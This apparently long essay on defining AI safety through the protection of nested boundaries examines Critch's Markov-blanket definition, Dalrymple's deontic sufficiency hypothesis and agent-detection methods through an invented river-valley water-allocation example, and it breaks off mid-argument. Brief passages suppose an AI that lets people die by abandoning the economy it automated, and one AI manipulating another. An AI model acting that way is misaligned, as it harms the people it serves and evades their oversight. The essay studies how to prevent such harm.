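# Whose boundaries should a safe AI protect? Individuals, families, firms, states, ecosystems and AI systems

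## Background: boundaries as a definition of safety, and the problem of nesting

A safety specification states what an AI system must not do, precisely enough that people or software can check the system's plans and actions against it. Engineers write similar specifications for lifts (the doors never open between floors) and aircraft. Nobody has a satisfactory one for AI systems that act across a whole economy. Since 2022, a small group of AI safety researchers has proposed that an AI is safe if it does not violate the boundaries of the beings and systems that matter. These are nested, as a person is in a family and a family is in a state, so whoever writes the specification has to decide whose boundaries count and which take priority when they conflict.

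### What a safety specification is for

The specification is one of three components of the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, the specification defines which courses of events in that model are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's plan stays within them. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes a typical specification as an upper limit on the probability of some harmful outcome, measured against what would happen if the AI did nothing. For example, an AI that runs a reservoir might have to prove that it raises the chance of the town's taps running dry this year by no more than one percentage point. A verifier can check a proof of that, but not of an instruction as imprecise as "treat the town well".

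In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), Dalrymple argued for formal specifications on two grounds. People judge outcomes informally and inconsistently, disagreeing both with each other and with themselves, and the written bright lines of the law have greatly reduced bad conduct over history. He acknowledged that people are poor at evaluating formal statements of even a few hundred lines, but hoped that compact concepts and the kind of line-by-line review that keeps very large codebases reliable would help. He was warier about relying on AI assistants, though he hoped they would help too. These arguments concern the form of a specification and leave its content open.

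### Why boundaries and not values

Human values are the natural first candidate for defining safety, but the first problem listed in Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) is that value is fragile and hard to specify. The problem is still open, and the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) counts 24 research agendas that address it. Dalrymple would rather specify the absence of a catastrophe and add a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, to leave time to work on values later.

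That still requires some account of what a catastrophe is, which boundaries are meant to supply. Chris Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, quotes a January 2023 remark by Dalrymple that his favourite target for AI is to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considers far less ambitious and less idiosyncratic than human values. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, illustrates the appeal with a bacterium. One can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing what it prefers or whether it prefers anything. The bacterium is an easy case because its membrane is visible under a microscope, whereas the boundary of a mind or a firm is harder to identify.

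The notion of a boundary in this literature comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, means a layer, physical or cognitive, that separates a living system from its environment and whose location is more than that system's own opinion. He warns readers not to take it for "an arbitrary constraint or social norm", and because many did so anyway, Lakin prefers the word "membrane". Critch gives six examples:

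- the membrane of a cell
- a person's skin
- the fence around a family's yard
- the firewall around a local computer network
- the lasting separation of two social groups
- the border of a state

The list deliberately runs from a single cell to a country of millions, because Critch wants to cover things that one would call living systems but might hesitate to call agents, such as a country whose government is at odds with itself. His immediate interest was bargaining theory, where a boundary gives each party something protected to fall back on if it walks away. But the examples also fit inside one another. A cell is inside a person's skin, the person is often inside a fence, and the fence is inside a national border. Critch's post has no rule for what to do when protecting an outer boundary means breaching an inner one.

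A boundary separates, but it also lets things through. Critch gives the example of an employee who would like to hug the boss, in a culture where people ask before they touch. With permission, the hug crosses the boss's boundary and does no wrong. In a later dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple noted that an AI that protected skin too zealously would stop a surgeon's scalpel even when the patient had agreed to the operation. A boundary crossing is therefore any influence that passes a boundary, welcome or not. A boundary violation is a crossing that bypasses or overrides the system's own way of deciding what to let in or out. A person decides through consent, while a cooperative or a province uses some procedure, and its members may dispute the result.

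### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a fairly small set of prohibitions could secure human survival without a full theory of value ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). In the 2022 post, he represents the prohibitions as features of trajectories, which are finite courses of events in the world model. Each feature assigns a trajectory a number that is at most zero. Zero means that the AI has kept to that prohibition throughout, and lower numbers mean worse breaches. Dalrymple hypothesizes that people can understand the features, that humanity very probably survives if all of them stay near zero, and that it is feasible to keep them at zero with high probability, using technology within reach of present science.

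He has compared this to protecting someone's hearing, which can be done without understanding music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The property he wants should follow from the principles that humanity would endorse on full reflection, and should itself imply that the AI does not kill everyone. An enormous range of properties would meet both conditions, and he thought it quite plausible, based on work by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, that respect for boundaries is one of them.

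Test cases that a reader raised in response to Lakin's post on membranes show how little such prohibitions cover. Dalrymple answered them in January 2024. He said that sealing someone inside their house with concrete probably violates their boundary, but withholding a cure from a dying person does not, because he does not count an omission as an impact. Destroying all of a person's food sources without touching their body is also "almost surely not" a violation. He called advertising a weak point of the concept, since an advertisement reaches a person through the ordinary senses and may still do damage. His technical criterion is roughly whether the AI's act makes a model of the person as a separate system predict less accurately than it otherwise would.

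Food, clean water and breathable air therefore need clauses of their own, as positive tasks for the AI beside the prohibitions. This matters for any AI that manages resources, because nearly everything it could do to harm a person happens before anything reaches that person's skin. One commenter on Lakin's compilation imagines an AI that automates the economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, but on a strict reading the AI has breached nobody's boundary. The clauses on water and food would catch that case, but only for the goods on the list. A commenter on the membranes post suspects that every precise definition will either leave some easily described way to destroy a person without piercing the membrane, or draw the membrane so wide that everybody constantly pierces everybody else's. Another reader pointed out that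 nobody has derived this. That seems right, though nobody has produced a definition that would refute the commenter's claim.

Dalrymple's plainest answer about whose boundaries he has in mind comes from a February 2024 dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and Dalrymple, 2024). He agreed "to first order" that the concept concerns moral patients (beings whose interests count for their own sake), namely humans, then "to some degree" plants and animals, and "maybe" nations, institutions and other things. His ultimate aim is to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. "To some degree" and "maybe" are reasonable words in a conversation, but a verifier cannot check a plan against them, so somebody has to replace them with a list.

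### What became of the programme

Lakin and others held a Conceptual Boundaries Workshop in February 2024, with Critch, Dalrymple and Garrabrant among the thirteen participants, and a five-day Mathematical Boundaries Workshop in Berkeley that April. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $40,000. After the April workshop's expenses, Lakin's funding report on Manifund lists three grants of $3,000 to $4,100 each. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) records that one participant came away convinced that double categorical systems theory, a mathematical account of how systems compose from parts, is the natural language for boundaries. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, now funds work on that theory.

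It does so under Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had dropped its machine-learning strand because commercial AI models were improving so fast that they would soon supply the same abilities. He has since left. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, he says that the premise of his original plan, that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, no longer holds. Ammann now directs the programme, which runs to the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity. The thesis Ammann published in May 2026 does not use boundaries as a criterion of safety or mention the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. But it lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications, and it sets aside a strand of research on how the people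 affected by a specification can deliberate and bargain over it. The best-funded project to come out of Dalrymple's plan is therefore building tools for checking specifications, while the question of whose boundaries a specification should include has advanced little since the 2024 dialogue.

### The nesting problem

Suppose someone writes the list and gives standing to persons, households, firms, towns and states. (A system has standing if the specification protects its boundary for that system's own sake.) Neighbours can come into conflict too, but nesting adds a separate difficulty that the list doesn't resolve. A collective acts through its members and upon them, so the same act can be internal to the collective and still cross a member's boundary. If an AI shields the collective's decision from outside interference, it leaves the member exposed, but if it shields the member, it interferes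 with the collective.

This problem affects the third part of Dalrymple's hypothesis, which concerns feasibility. Suppose each protected system has its own score, with zero meaning no violation. A plan meets the specification only if it keeps every score near zero. If every available plan pushes at least one score well below zero, the verifier rejects them all. Each additional protected system adds a condition that could rule out the remaining plans.

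One could add up the scores and take the plan with the best total. Lakin considered something like this in an exchange under the compilation, after a commenter objected that people constantly intrude on one another, on animals, on organisations and on communities, and that no single rule could resolve the conflicts between so many levels. Lakin replied that the theory might need a clause about minimising net violations, but he disliked how close this comes to utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best sum of consequences. A more practical objection is that someone must first decide how heavily to weigh a breach of a household against a breach of a state, and that decision already determines who loses.

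### A river valley

In an invented example, an AI allocates 100 units of water each season in a river valley. Mara lives there in a household of three, which belongs to a farming cooperative and draws two units of water a season from the cooperative's canal. The household is also part of a town, and both the town and the cooperative are in a province whose law governs the river. The river ends in a wetland that belongs to no association and dries out when too little water reaches it. A second AI bargains for the cooperative. This summer is dry, and requests for water total 120 units.

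Now the cooperative's members vote, by their usual procedure, to send the household's two units to the orchards. The allocating AI can deliver the water to the canal and let the vote stand, which leaves Mara's taps dry. Or it can pipe two units past the cooperative to Mara's door, which overrides the cooperative's way of deciding. An instruction to respect the boundaries of persons, households and cooperatives rules out both. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because water still flows to somebody if the gates are left as they are. It is also doubtful, on Dalrymple's reading of a violation, that the dry taps breach Mara's boundary at all. They may breach only the separate clause on clean water.

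Whoever writes this AI's specification has eight decisions to make, in roughly this order:

1. Find the candidate boundaries. Does the valley data show a cooperative as a distinct system, or just forty farms that share a canal?
2. Select the ones that count for their own sake. The wetland may deserve protection as a living system, or only because the town likes clean wells.
3. Delimit each of them. Mara's boundary might stop at her skin or extend to the tap, the garden and the two units.
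4. Rank them, with a priority rule for cases like the vote on the orchards.
5. Authorise someone to open a collective's boundary. If the cooperative's chair agrees to give up water, has the cooperative agreed?
6. Include or exclude AI systems. The cooperative's bargaining AI has an inside and an outside too, and the allocating AI could probe or manipulate it.
7. Guard against entrenchment. The present shares may reflect an old injustice, and an AI that protects them makes them harder to change.
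8. Test whether the finished system respects boundaries at every level, including those of people who, like Mara, appear in the data only as part of a larger customer.

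## Finding the candidate boundaries at each level

The AI that allocates water in the river valley receives numbers for gate positions, flow rates, meter readings and payments, none of which has a label such as "household" or "cooperative". Before people can argue over whose boundary deserves protection, they need a way to tell from those numbers where one system ends and its surroundings begin. Critch's formal definition of a boundary is a natural place to start because it is precise enough to calculate with, but a small calculation about two people with a cold shows that the definition is not enough on its own to find these boundaries.

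### Critch's definition

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, begins with the whole world. At each time step t the world is in some state that includes every detail, and the next state depends, partly by chance, only on the present one. He splits that state into four parts:

- V, the viscera, which is the inside of the living system
- A, the active boundary, meaning the features that the inside mostly controls (roughly, actions)
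- P, the passive boundary, meaning the features that the environment mostly controls (roughly, perceptions)
- E, the environment, which is everything else

For Mara, V includes her memories and blood chemistry, A includes her speech and movements, P includes the activity in her eyes and ears, and E includes everything else, from the kitchen table to the moon. The parts need not be regions of space, but everything must belong to exactly one of them.

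If Mara's boundary were perfect, the environment could affect her inside only through P, and her inside could affect the environment only through A. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two sides this way a Markov blanket. Once you know the blanket's state, learning about one side gives you no further information about the other. Critch's blanket is directed, because it has separate channels for inward and outward influence, and approximate, because real boundaries leak. He measures the leaks with conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces your uncertainty about X when you already know Z.

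$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\, I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\, I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

"Agg" stands for some way of combining the time steps, such as taking the average or the maximum. The first formula measures how much better an observer who already knows everything about Mara's current inside state, actions and perceptions could predict her next inside state and actions by also looking at the environment. If the prediction improves, something is reaching her without passing through her perceptions. A drug that she cannot taste would register as infiltration, but a remark would not, because she hears it. In exfiltration, something inside her reaches the environment without passing through her actions, as when a scanner reads her thoughts before she acts on them.

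The remaining part of the definition is a decision rule, which takes the present V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. Because the rule does not use E, it can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The rule need not be clever, since Critch's error measure tracks how well an observer could use it to predict the system, and someone who gambles badly can still be very predictable. Critch does require the rule to perpetuate itself, a condition that is deliberately circular. Mara eats, locks the door and stays out of the river in flood, and because she does these things she continues to have the skin, senses and habits that the same rule describes.

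Critch adds a matching condition for the surroundings, which he calls a situation rule. The organism survives only if the environment is also "sufficiently hospitable", meaning that its behaviour leaves the boundary intact. A valley with no water fails this condition whatever Mara decides. His account of survival therefore covers food and water, which Dalrymple had to add as separate tasks.

Infiltration alone is not enough to distinguish a welcome crossing from a violation. Critch's example is two paramecia (single-celled organisms) that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If one opens its membrane in a way that leaves the other's decision rule free to determine whether it opens too, there is a crossing but no violation. The question of who may make that decision for a group comes later.

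### Dalrymple's test for a single act

Infiltration describes a system over a stretch of time, but a verifier has to judge particular acts. Dalrymple's criterion of worsened prediction is meant to do that, and he gave its exact form in a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*. The criterion compares two models built from the same variables. The boundary model allows influence between inside and outside only through the proper channels, while the augmented model allows any influence. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the boundary model's predictions worse, relative to the augmented model's, than they would have been without the act.

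The two measures are closely related. If we count prediction errors in bits, and each model is the best of its kind, the inward gap between the models is exactly Critch's infiltration. Dalrymple's test then checks whether an act adds infiltration compared with what would have happened anyway. Sealing someone in their house with concrete adds error because the model expects people to be able to walk out. Pouring more concrete around someone who is already effectively a prisoner adds none, so it doesn't count as a violation. Dalrymple accepts this awkward consequence, though it means the test gives the least protection to people whose boundaries are already badly damaged.

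### Two people and a cold

We can leave aside the third member of Mara's household and consider only Mara and her brother, who are passing a virus back and forth. Every evening, each is either ill or well. On the first evening, a separate fair coin flip determines whether each is ill. Each night, anyone who is ill recovers and infects the other, so each is ill the next evening exactly when the other was ill the evening before. Neither perceives the virus or acts on it, so A and P can stay blank.

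Suppose the candidate system is Mara alone, so that V is her health and her brother's health belongs to E. Her health today doesn't help predict her health tomorrow, so an observer who looks only at her has one bit of uncertainty. An observer who also looks at her brother has none. Her infiltration is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit per night, and the same reasoning gives 1 bit for her brother. If the boundary is drawn around both of them, infiltration is 0, because their health today completely determines their health tomorrow and the rest of the world adds nothing to the prediction.

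| Candidate system | Infiltration (bits per night) | Exfiltration (bits per night) |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1 | 1 |
| Her brother | 1 | 1 |
| The two together | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, the pair is a better-defined system than either person. An AI that searched for low scores would find the household and protect it from outsiders, but would have no reason to protect its members from one another. If Mara's brother slipped a drug into her tea, her infiltration would rise and the household's would stay at zero. The effect is strongest among people who live most closely together, who also have the most opportunity to harm each other.

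Low scores are also too easy to get. Suppose there are two jars of pond life, one in Mara's kitchen and one in a museum abroad, each closed to its surroundings and subject to its own independent chance events. Each jar scores 0, and so does the pair considered as one system, because nothing outside the two helps to predict them. Dividing the score by the number of members doesn't help, since the result is still 0. The requirement about decisions doesn't help either, because the two jars' rules together form a rule for the pair, which describes it perfectly and perpetuates itself for as long as both jars survive. The extreme case is the entire world, which gets a perfect score because it has no environment.

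A low score therefore doesn't show that a boundary matters, and some boundaries that do matter, such as Mara's, score high. Critch was defining what a living system's boundary is, given a proposed way to divide up the world. He did not present the formula as a procedure for finding boundaries, but whoever writes the valley's specification needs such a procedure.

### Objections to the definition

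Garrabrant called the post his favourite thing he had read on the forum LessWrong in a year, but he disagreed with two of its foundations. He thought one of them, the clean split of the boundary into A and P, was especially unrealistic. Critch proposed to assign each feature using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among the contributors. A feature goes to A if V controls it more, and to P if E does. Garrabrant replied that this certainly produces a split by definition, but that some features will seem to belong to both sides or to neither. The gate on the cooperative's canal is an example, because the cooperative's staff open it but the level of the river determines how much water comes through. If the formula assigns the gate to P by 51 to 49, an outsider who pushes it is supplying an ordinary input, but a shift of two points would put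 the gate in A and make the same push count as infiltration.

Garrabrant also distrusts any model in which a thing persists along a line of time steps, because he thinks that time, like a boundary, is mostly a matter of what screens off what. He had no replacement to offer. Time steps also raise a more practical problem that doesn't depend on his view of time. Critch wrote that he didn't think the length of a step was crucial, but it changes the infiltration score. With steps of a few milliseconds, a neighbour's remark reaches Mara's ears in one step and her mind in a later one, and infiltration is zero. With steps of a day, the neighbour's intention to speak is in the environment this morning and Mara has changed her mind by tomorrow morning, but neither reading of her perceptions contains the remark, so the formula counts the change as infiltration. An AI that reads the valley's data once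 a day would see violations in almost every conversation.

A third objection, which Abram Demski (2023) credits to Sam Eisenstat in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, concerns things that move. Suppose the world is represented as a graph whose nodes stand for small regions of space at particular moments. Mara will walk to the river if she hears the gates open, and into town if she doesn't. A fixed set of nodes that covers both routes includes a lot of empty air, while a set limited to the places where she is certain to be no longer covers her once she sets off. One could give Mara a node for each moment of her life, wherever she is, but drawing that graph requires having already found her, which is what the blanket was meant to do.

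John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, answered that a blanket need not be a fixed set of nodes. It can be any variables that make the inside and the outside independent, such as the temperature of Mara's skin, wherever her skin is. Demski accepted this and added a note that the original argument had assumed too much. Wentworth granted that the simplest set-up lacks some account of where the agent is. But Demski pointed out that such variables are no longer tied to a graph of causes, so it is hard to say which of them carry influence inward and which outward. Critch's definition depends on that distinction.

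Markov blankets began as a property of statistical models, in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that living things persist by keeping their sensations close to what they predict, and writers on this theory have come to treat Markov blankets as real boundaries of organisms. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues call the two ideas Pearl blankets and Friston blankets, and argue that accepting the first doesn't justify the second without further premises about the world.

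This criticism only partly applies to Critch, because his W is meant to be the world itself in full detail. But no AI will have W. It will have a model with a chosen set of variables, and its blankets will be features of that model. If the valley's records list Mara's household under "cooperative, canal 3", a model built from them has no variable for her, and no calculation can find a boundary around her.

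Finally, a separation may exist without anybody maintaining it. Lakin has raised this about isolated groups. Two villages on opposite sides of a mountain range may have no influence on each other for centuries, though neither does anything to stay separate. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* makes a similar point about rocks, which have clear edges and outlast people but are not agents. A commenter replied that a hammer blow destroys the rock, whereas a person who takes the same blow is injured but acts to stay in one piece. That seems the right distinction, but measuring infiltration won't reveal it in data from a year when nothing disturbed either of them, because the person and the rock will both look well sealed. Telling them apart requires knowing what each would do under pressure.

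### Treating the group as an agent

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems, takes another approach and asks whether it makes sense to model a collective as an agent. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between predicting a thing from physical laws, from what it was designed to do, and from the beliefs and goals we attribute to it, which he called the intentional stance. By this test, it makes sense to model a firm as an agent if you can predict it better by supposing that it wants market share than by tracking its employees one by one.

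In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit says he does not yet have a satisfactory account of what separates a real higher-level agent from a collection of agents who happen to be together. He wants a mathematical theory of the relation between a group and its members, to complement game theory, which handles relations between parties on the same level. His main requirement is that the objects at every level be of the same kind. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, fails this requirement because the agents' votes produce a decision, which is not itself an agent that could join something larger. He also wants the objects to have goals, including goals about other levels, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

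Kulveit's best example of what is missing is the cult, which he describes in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (*Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*) as a group that takes agency away from its members. The members say they approve of the cult, and their preferences match its own, so standard tools detect no conflict. In a family that works well, by contrast, membership leaves people more able to do what they want. Kulveit knows of no formalism that expresses this difference. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, an earlier way to divide an agent from its environment, do not represent goals. Models of markets and traders include influence in both directions, but only of a narrow sort.

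The cult example also shows a problem with using the intentional stance to choose which systems to protect. A cult is easy to predict as a single agent, but its members become harder to see as individual agents with purposes of their own. The test would therefore rank the cult as a strong candidate for protection and its members as weak ones, much as the infiltration score did with the household.

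Two recent papers formalise parts of this programme. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on whatever the agent tends to bring about. It represents a group the same way, using the weighted geometric average of its members' distributions, rescaled to add up to one. A member's welfare is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the outcome. The member benefits from belonging to the group if this average is higher when outcomes are drawn from the group's distribution than when they are drawn from its own.

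A small example shows how everyone can gain from pooling. Mara and an orchard owner can send water to the houses, send it to the orchards, or repair the leaking canal. Each puts a probability of 0.699 on the repair, 0.3 on their own favourite and 0.001 on the other's. Pooling with equal weights puts about 0.95 on the repair and raises each one's expected welfare from −0.62 to −0.53. Without the repair, they could not both gain. Lee and colleagues prove that when two agents differ over only two outcomes, as in the cooperative's vote between houses and orchards, no weights can make one better off without making the other worse off. They prove a similar impossibility, for any number of outcomes, for groups that take the ordinary weighted average, which amounts to picking a member at random and letting that member decide.

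This at least partly meets Kulveit's demand for a single kind of object. But it has no obvious way to express what a group wants from its members, and the agents the paper describes are tendencies inside a neural network, which are very different from farmers.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns the intentional stance into a measurement. The researchers simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total, and each country sets its pollution level by some voting procedure. The researchers then altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a much simpler model. It had five agents, one per country, each with preferences of the same mathematical form as a citizen's.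 They compared its predictions with the prediction that pollution levels would not change.

With median voting, where the middle preference wins, the five-agent model cut the error by 89 per cent. With the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, under which voters report how much an outcome is worth to them and pay for the costs they impose on others, it cut the error by 95 per cent. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the model did 9 per cent worse than the yardstick. So in this simulation, whether a country behaves like an agent depends on its voting procedure, and a population may pass the test under one constitution but fail it under another. The set-up favours a clean result because the preferences have a convenient form and everyone plays the equilibrium, but the test is still quantitative and a candidate can fail it.

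Anything counts as a perfect agent if you suppose that it doesn't care what happens, because then whatever it does is optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude such cases, by calling an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes with its circumstances.

### A crowd, a wetland and a remote company

The two tests come apart on cases that a specification writer is likely to meet.

When a football crowd leaves the stadium at the final whistle, each spectator has a reasonably good boundary, and the whistle reaches them all through their ears. If they hardly affect one another, the argument about the jars applies, so the crowd leaks no more than its members do and passes the infiltration test. It fails under the intentional stance, because "the crowd wants to go home" predicts nothing that "each of these people wants to go home" doesn't. Kulveit agreed when Claude suggested that a random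 crowd fails for this reason. A crush at the exits would complicate the infiltration test because people would push each other about, but the crowd still wouldn't have a purpose.

The wetland at the end of the river is harder. Water, silt, seeds and birds come and go, and it has no sense organs, so somebody has to decide what belongs to P. The wetland scores well almost by definition if P covers every place where water can enter, including the ground below, but if P covers only the main inlet, seepage counts as infiltration. The agent test is also unsettled. Claude asked Kulveit whether an ecosystem is an agent, but the conversation moved on without an answer. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes stricter conditions: a collective of organisms counts as a higher-level agent only if there is evidence that it regenerates its own constraints, has its own standard of viability, and senses and controls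 things in ways that the agency of its parts does not fully account for. A wetland might meet the first condition, because reeds slow the water, which then drops silt that supports more reeds. It is hard to see what would count as evidence for the third. None of this settles whether the wetland deserves protection, since a system can matter without being an agent.

A company whose staff all work from home in different countries has no physical boundary, but it can still have the kind Critch and Dalrymple describe, because both define boundaries over variables rather than places. The company's inside could be its accounts and internal messages, its perceptions the orders and emails that arrive, and its actions the payments and products that go out. But outside events also affect the company through its employees' home lives. When a programmer's child has a fever, the release slips by a week,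 even though the fever did not come in through the company's inbox. Staff also join and leave, so the blanket has to follow a role from one person to the next. The company probably does worse than the football crowd on infiltration, but it does far better as an agent, because a competitor can predict that it will match a price cut without knowing the name of anyone who works there.

So the crowd has a well-sealed boundary but no agency, while the company is an agent with a poorly sealed boundary. Using only one of the tests would put the wrong one on the list. It makes more sense to use a boundary score to describe how well sealed a candidate is, and to look for other evidence that the candidate exists.

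### Detection software

Several groups have tried to automate the search for boundaries. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, wrote an algorithm that labels every observed element as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change over time, which is a practical answer to the worry about things that move. Like critics of the free energy principle, they hold that the presence of a Markov blanket shows only that one could divide the system there. Blankets are everywhere, so they need a further principle for choosing among them. They use Occam's razor, preferring the division that gives the simplest overall account of the dynamics.

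They tried the algorithm on simulations. In Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, it found one of two divisions. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object and the still ones are the environment. In the other, the still balls in the middle are a boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right. Both match how people see the toy, which is encouraging, but the algorithm didn't always give the same answer. The other simulations were of a burning fuse, a chaotic system called the Lorenz attractor, and a cell. On the fuse, some runs identified the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object, although those runs scored lower on the algorithm's own measure of fit. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the method to product design, notes that it finds whichever blanket the data most strongly support, with no guidance about what that blanket should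 mean or do.

Gunnar Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised agent discovery*, aims at agents specifically. His program takes unlabelled data over time and works in stages:

1. It discards variables that hardly change.
2. It groups the rest into clusters that share a lot of information.
3. It checks whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, up to a small permitted leak.
4. If the check fails, it tries again with fewer clusters.
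5. It sorts each cluster's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

So far Zarncke has run it on simple simulated controllers that share an environment, and he writes that it can't yet discover agents in real-world data. Agents that interact or share resources quickly merge into one, by the same arithmetic as in the example of Mara and her brother. Separate devices that respond identically also merge, so a set of solar panels under the same sun is identified as a single agent. It is also likely to misclassify variables that rarely change.

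Each of these would do damage in the valley. The forty farms would merge because they share a canal, even if they had never formed a cooperative. Forty irrigation pumps would merge because their timers are identical. Mara's household draws the same two units every season, so the first stage would exclude it before the search began.

For the farms, the most useful tool may be one that measures interaction directly. Couture (2026), in *Telling coordination from coincidence*, compares a group with its "no-interaction twin", a model in which each member keeps its own habits and its own response to recorded outside causes, but no member influences another. The interaction share is the fraction of the twin's forecasting error that disappears when the forecast uses the group's real behaviour instead. If the members merely react to the same events, the share is zero.

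In 17 recordings of real fish schools, the interaction share ranged from 0.54 to 0.91. Couture also made false schools by shifting each fish's record in time, so that the fish in them had never met, and these scored between −0.10 and 0.07. Pairs and threes of zebrafish had small but measurable shares, which fell to zero when experimenters put them in the dark, where they can't see each other. In stock markets, he finds that coordination accounts for only a few per cent of the error. The two jars of pond life, which got a perfect infiltration score as a pair, would get an interaction share of zero, so this measure avoids the mistake made with the blanket measures.

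Couture proves that this method can't always tell real coordination from an outside cause that nobody recorded, because both can leave the same traces. If the farms all cut their use after a drought warning on the radio, and the AI's data include the weather but not radio broadcasts, the forty farms will look like a cooperative. The AI could trim one farm's supply for a week and watch whether the others make up the difference, as members of a cooperative with a sharing rule would. That would be good evidence, but the AI would be interfering with a farm to find out whose boundary the interference crosses. A cautious specification would therefore have the AI read the cooperative's membership roll and rules first.

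The same applies even more strongly to people. A population register reliably identifies Mara, which no detection method can currently do. Whoever writes the specification should enter the valley's residents by name and use the algorithms to look for groups missing from the registers.

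## Deciding which boundaries count: families, firms, states and ecosystems

The population register and the detection software together produce a list of candidates in the river valley: every resident, Mara's household, the cooperative, the town, the province and the wetland. A system on this list doesn't yet have standing, which means being protected for its own sake.

Proposals to define safety in terms of boundaries differ on whose boundaries should count. Dalrymple's phrase "existing sentient beings" leaves out firms and states. Critch, in a 2022 plan that Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, wanted principles that would apply "across species and scales of organization", which would include bacteria. A specification writer could count only individuals, add groups that make and act on judgments, give every detected boundary some weight, or count every living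 system.

### Acting, being harmed and being useful

Mara acts on her own judgment, she can be harmed, and other people depend on her. Other systems may have only some of these features. A newborn baby can be harmed long before it can carry out a plan. A firm carries out plans, but it isn't obvious that anything can be bad for the firm beyond what is bad for its staff, owners and customers. A flood wall can't act or suffer, but the town should protect it because people depend on it.

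The wetland is a hard case because "harm" has two meanings. If harm requires feeling, only the birds and other animals in the wetland can be harmed. If harm means damage to whatever keeps a system going, drying out harms the wetland itself, but breaking a lawnmower may then count as harming the lawnmower. Counting only systems that rebuild themselves would exclude lawnmowers and keep wetlands, but it would also include firms, which rebuild themselves by hiring.

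Usefulness is a good reason to protect something, but it doesn't give that thing standing. A specification that protects a wetland only because it keeps a town's wells clean would let the AI drain the wetland once the town had built a treatment plant.

### Counting only individuals

On the narrowest policy, only people and perhaps other animals that can feel have standing, and the specification protects collectives for their members' sake. The argument for this is that when a firm fails or a village empties, all the harm falls on individuals. The policy also avoids shielding a group from its own members, which matters for groups like the cult Kulveit discusses.

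A commenter under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* argues that to say what a group wants, someone has to choose a procedure for combining many people's wishes into one. Changing a detail of the procedure can change the result completely, or even give control to a few fanatics, and no fact makes one procedure the right one. An AI that serves "the group" therefore serves the result of someone's arbitrary choice, and a person whom that result would harm has had no real say in it. The commenter was attacking proposals for an AI that carries out the collective will of humanity. The argument is weaker against a cooperative whose members have adopted written rules, because they chose the procedure themselves.

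The main difficulty is that this policy brings back the problem of knowing what is good for people, which boundaries were supposed to spare the AI. If the AI falsified the count in the cooperative's ballot, it would touch nobody's skin and Mara's senses would work as usual, so the specification needs a separate clause to protect the ballot. That clause rests on a judgment that the members benefit from a cooperative that decides by vote. If the AI makes that judgment each time, it may conclude that the members would be better off without the cooperative and dissolve it for their sake. The writers can prevent this by making the judgment in advance and listing the cooperative's procedures. The cooperative would then have something much like standing, except that the writers could withdraw it if the cooperative turned against its members.

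### Groups that judge and act

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Part of their argument comes from a problem with voting on connected questions. Suppose the cooperative's rules require it to cut the orchards' water if the reservoir is low and the forecast is dry, and forbid the cut otherwise. A committee of three votes on each question.

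| | Is the reservoir low? | Is the forecast dry? | Should we cut the orchards' water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treasurer | Yes | No | No |
| Secretary | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

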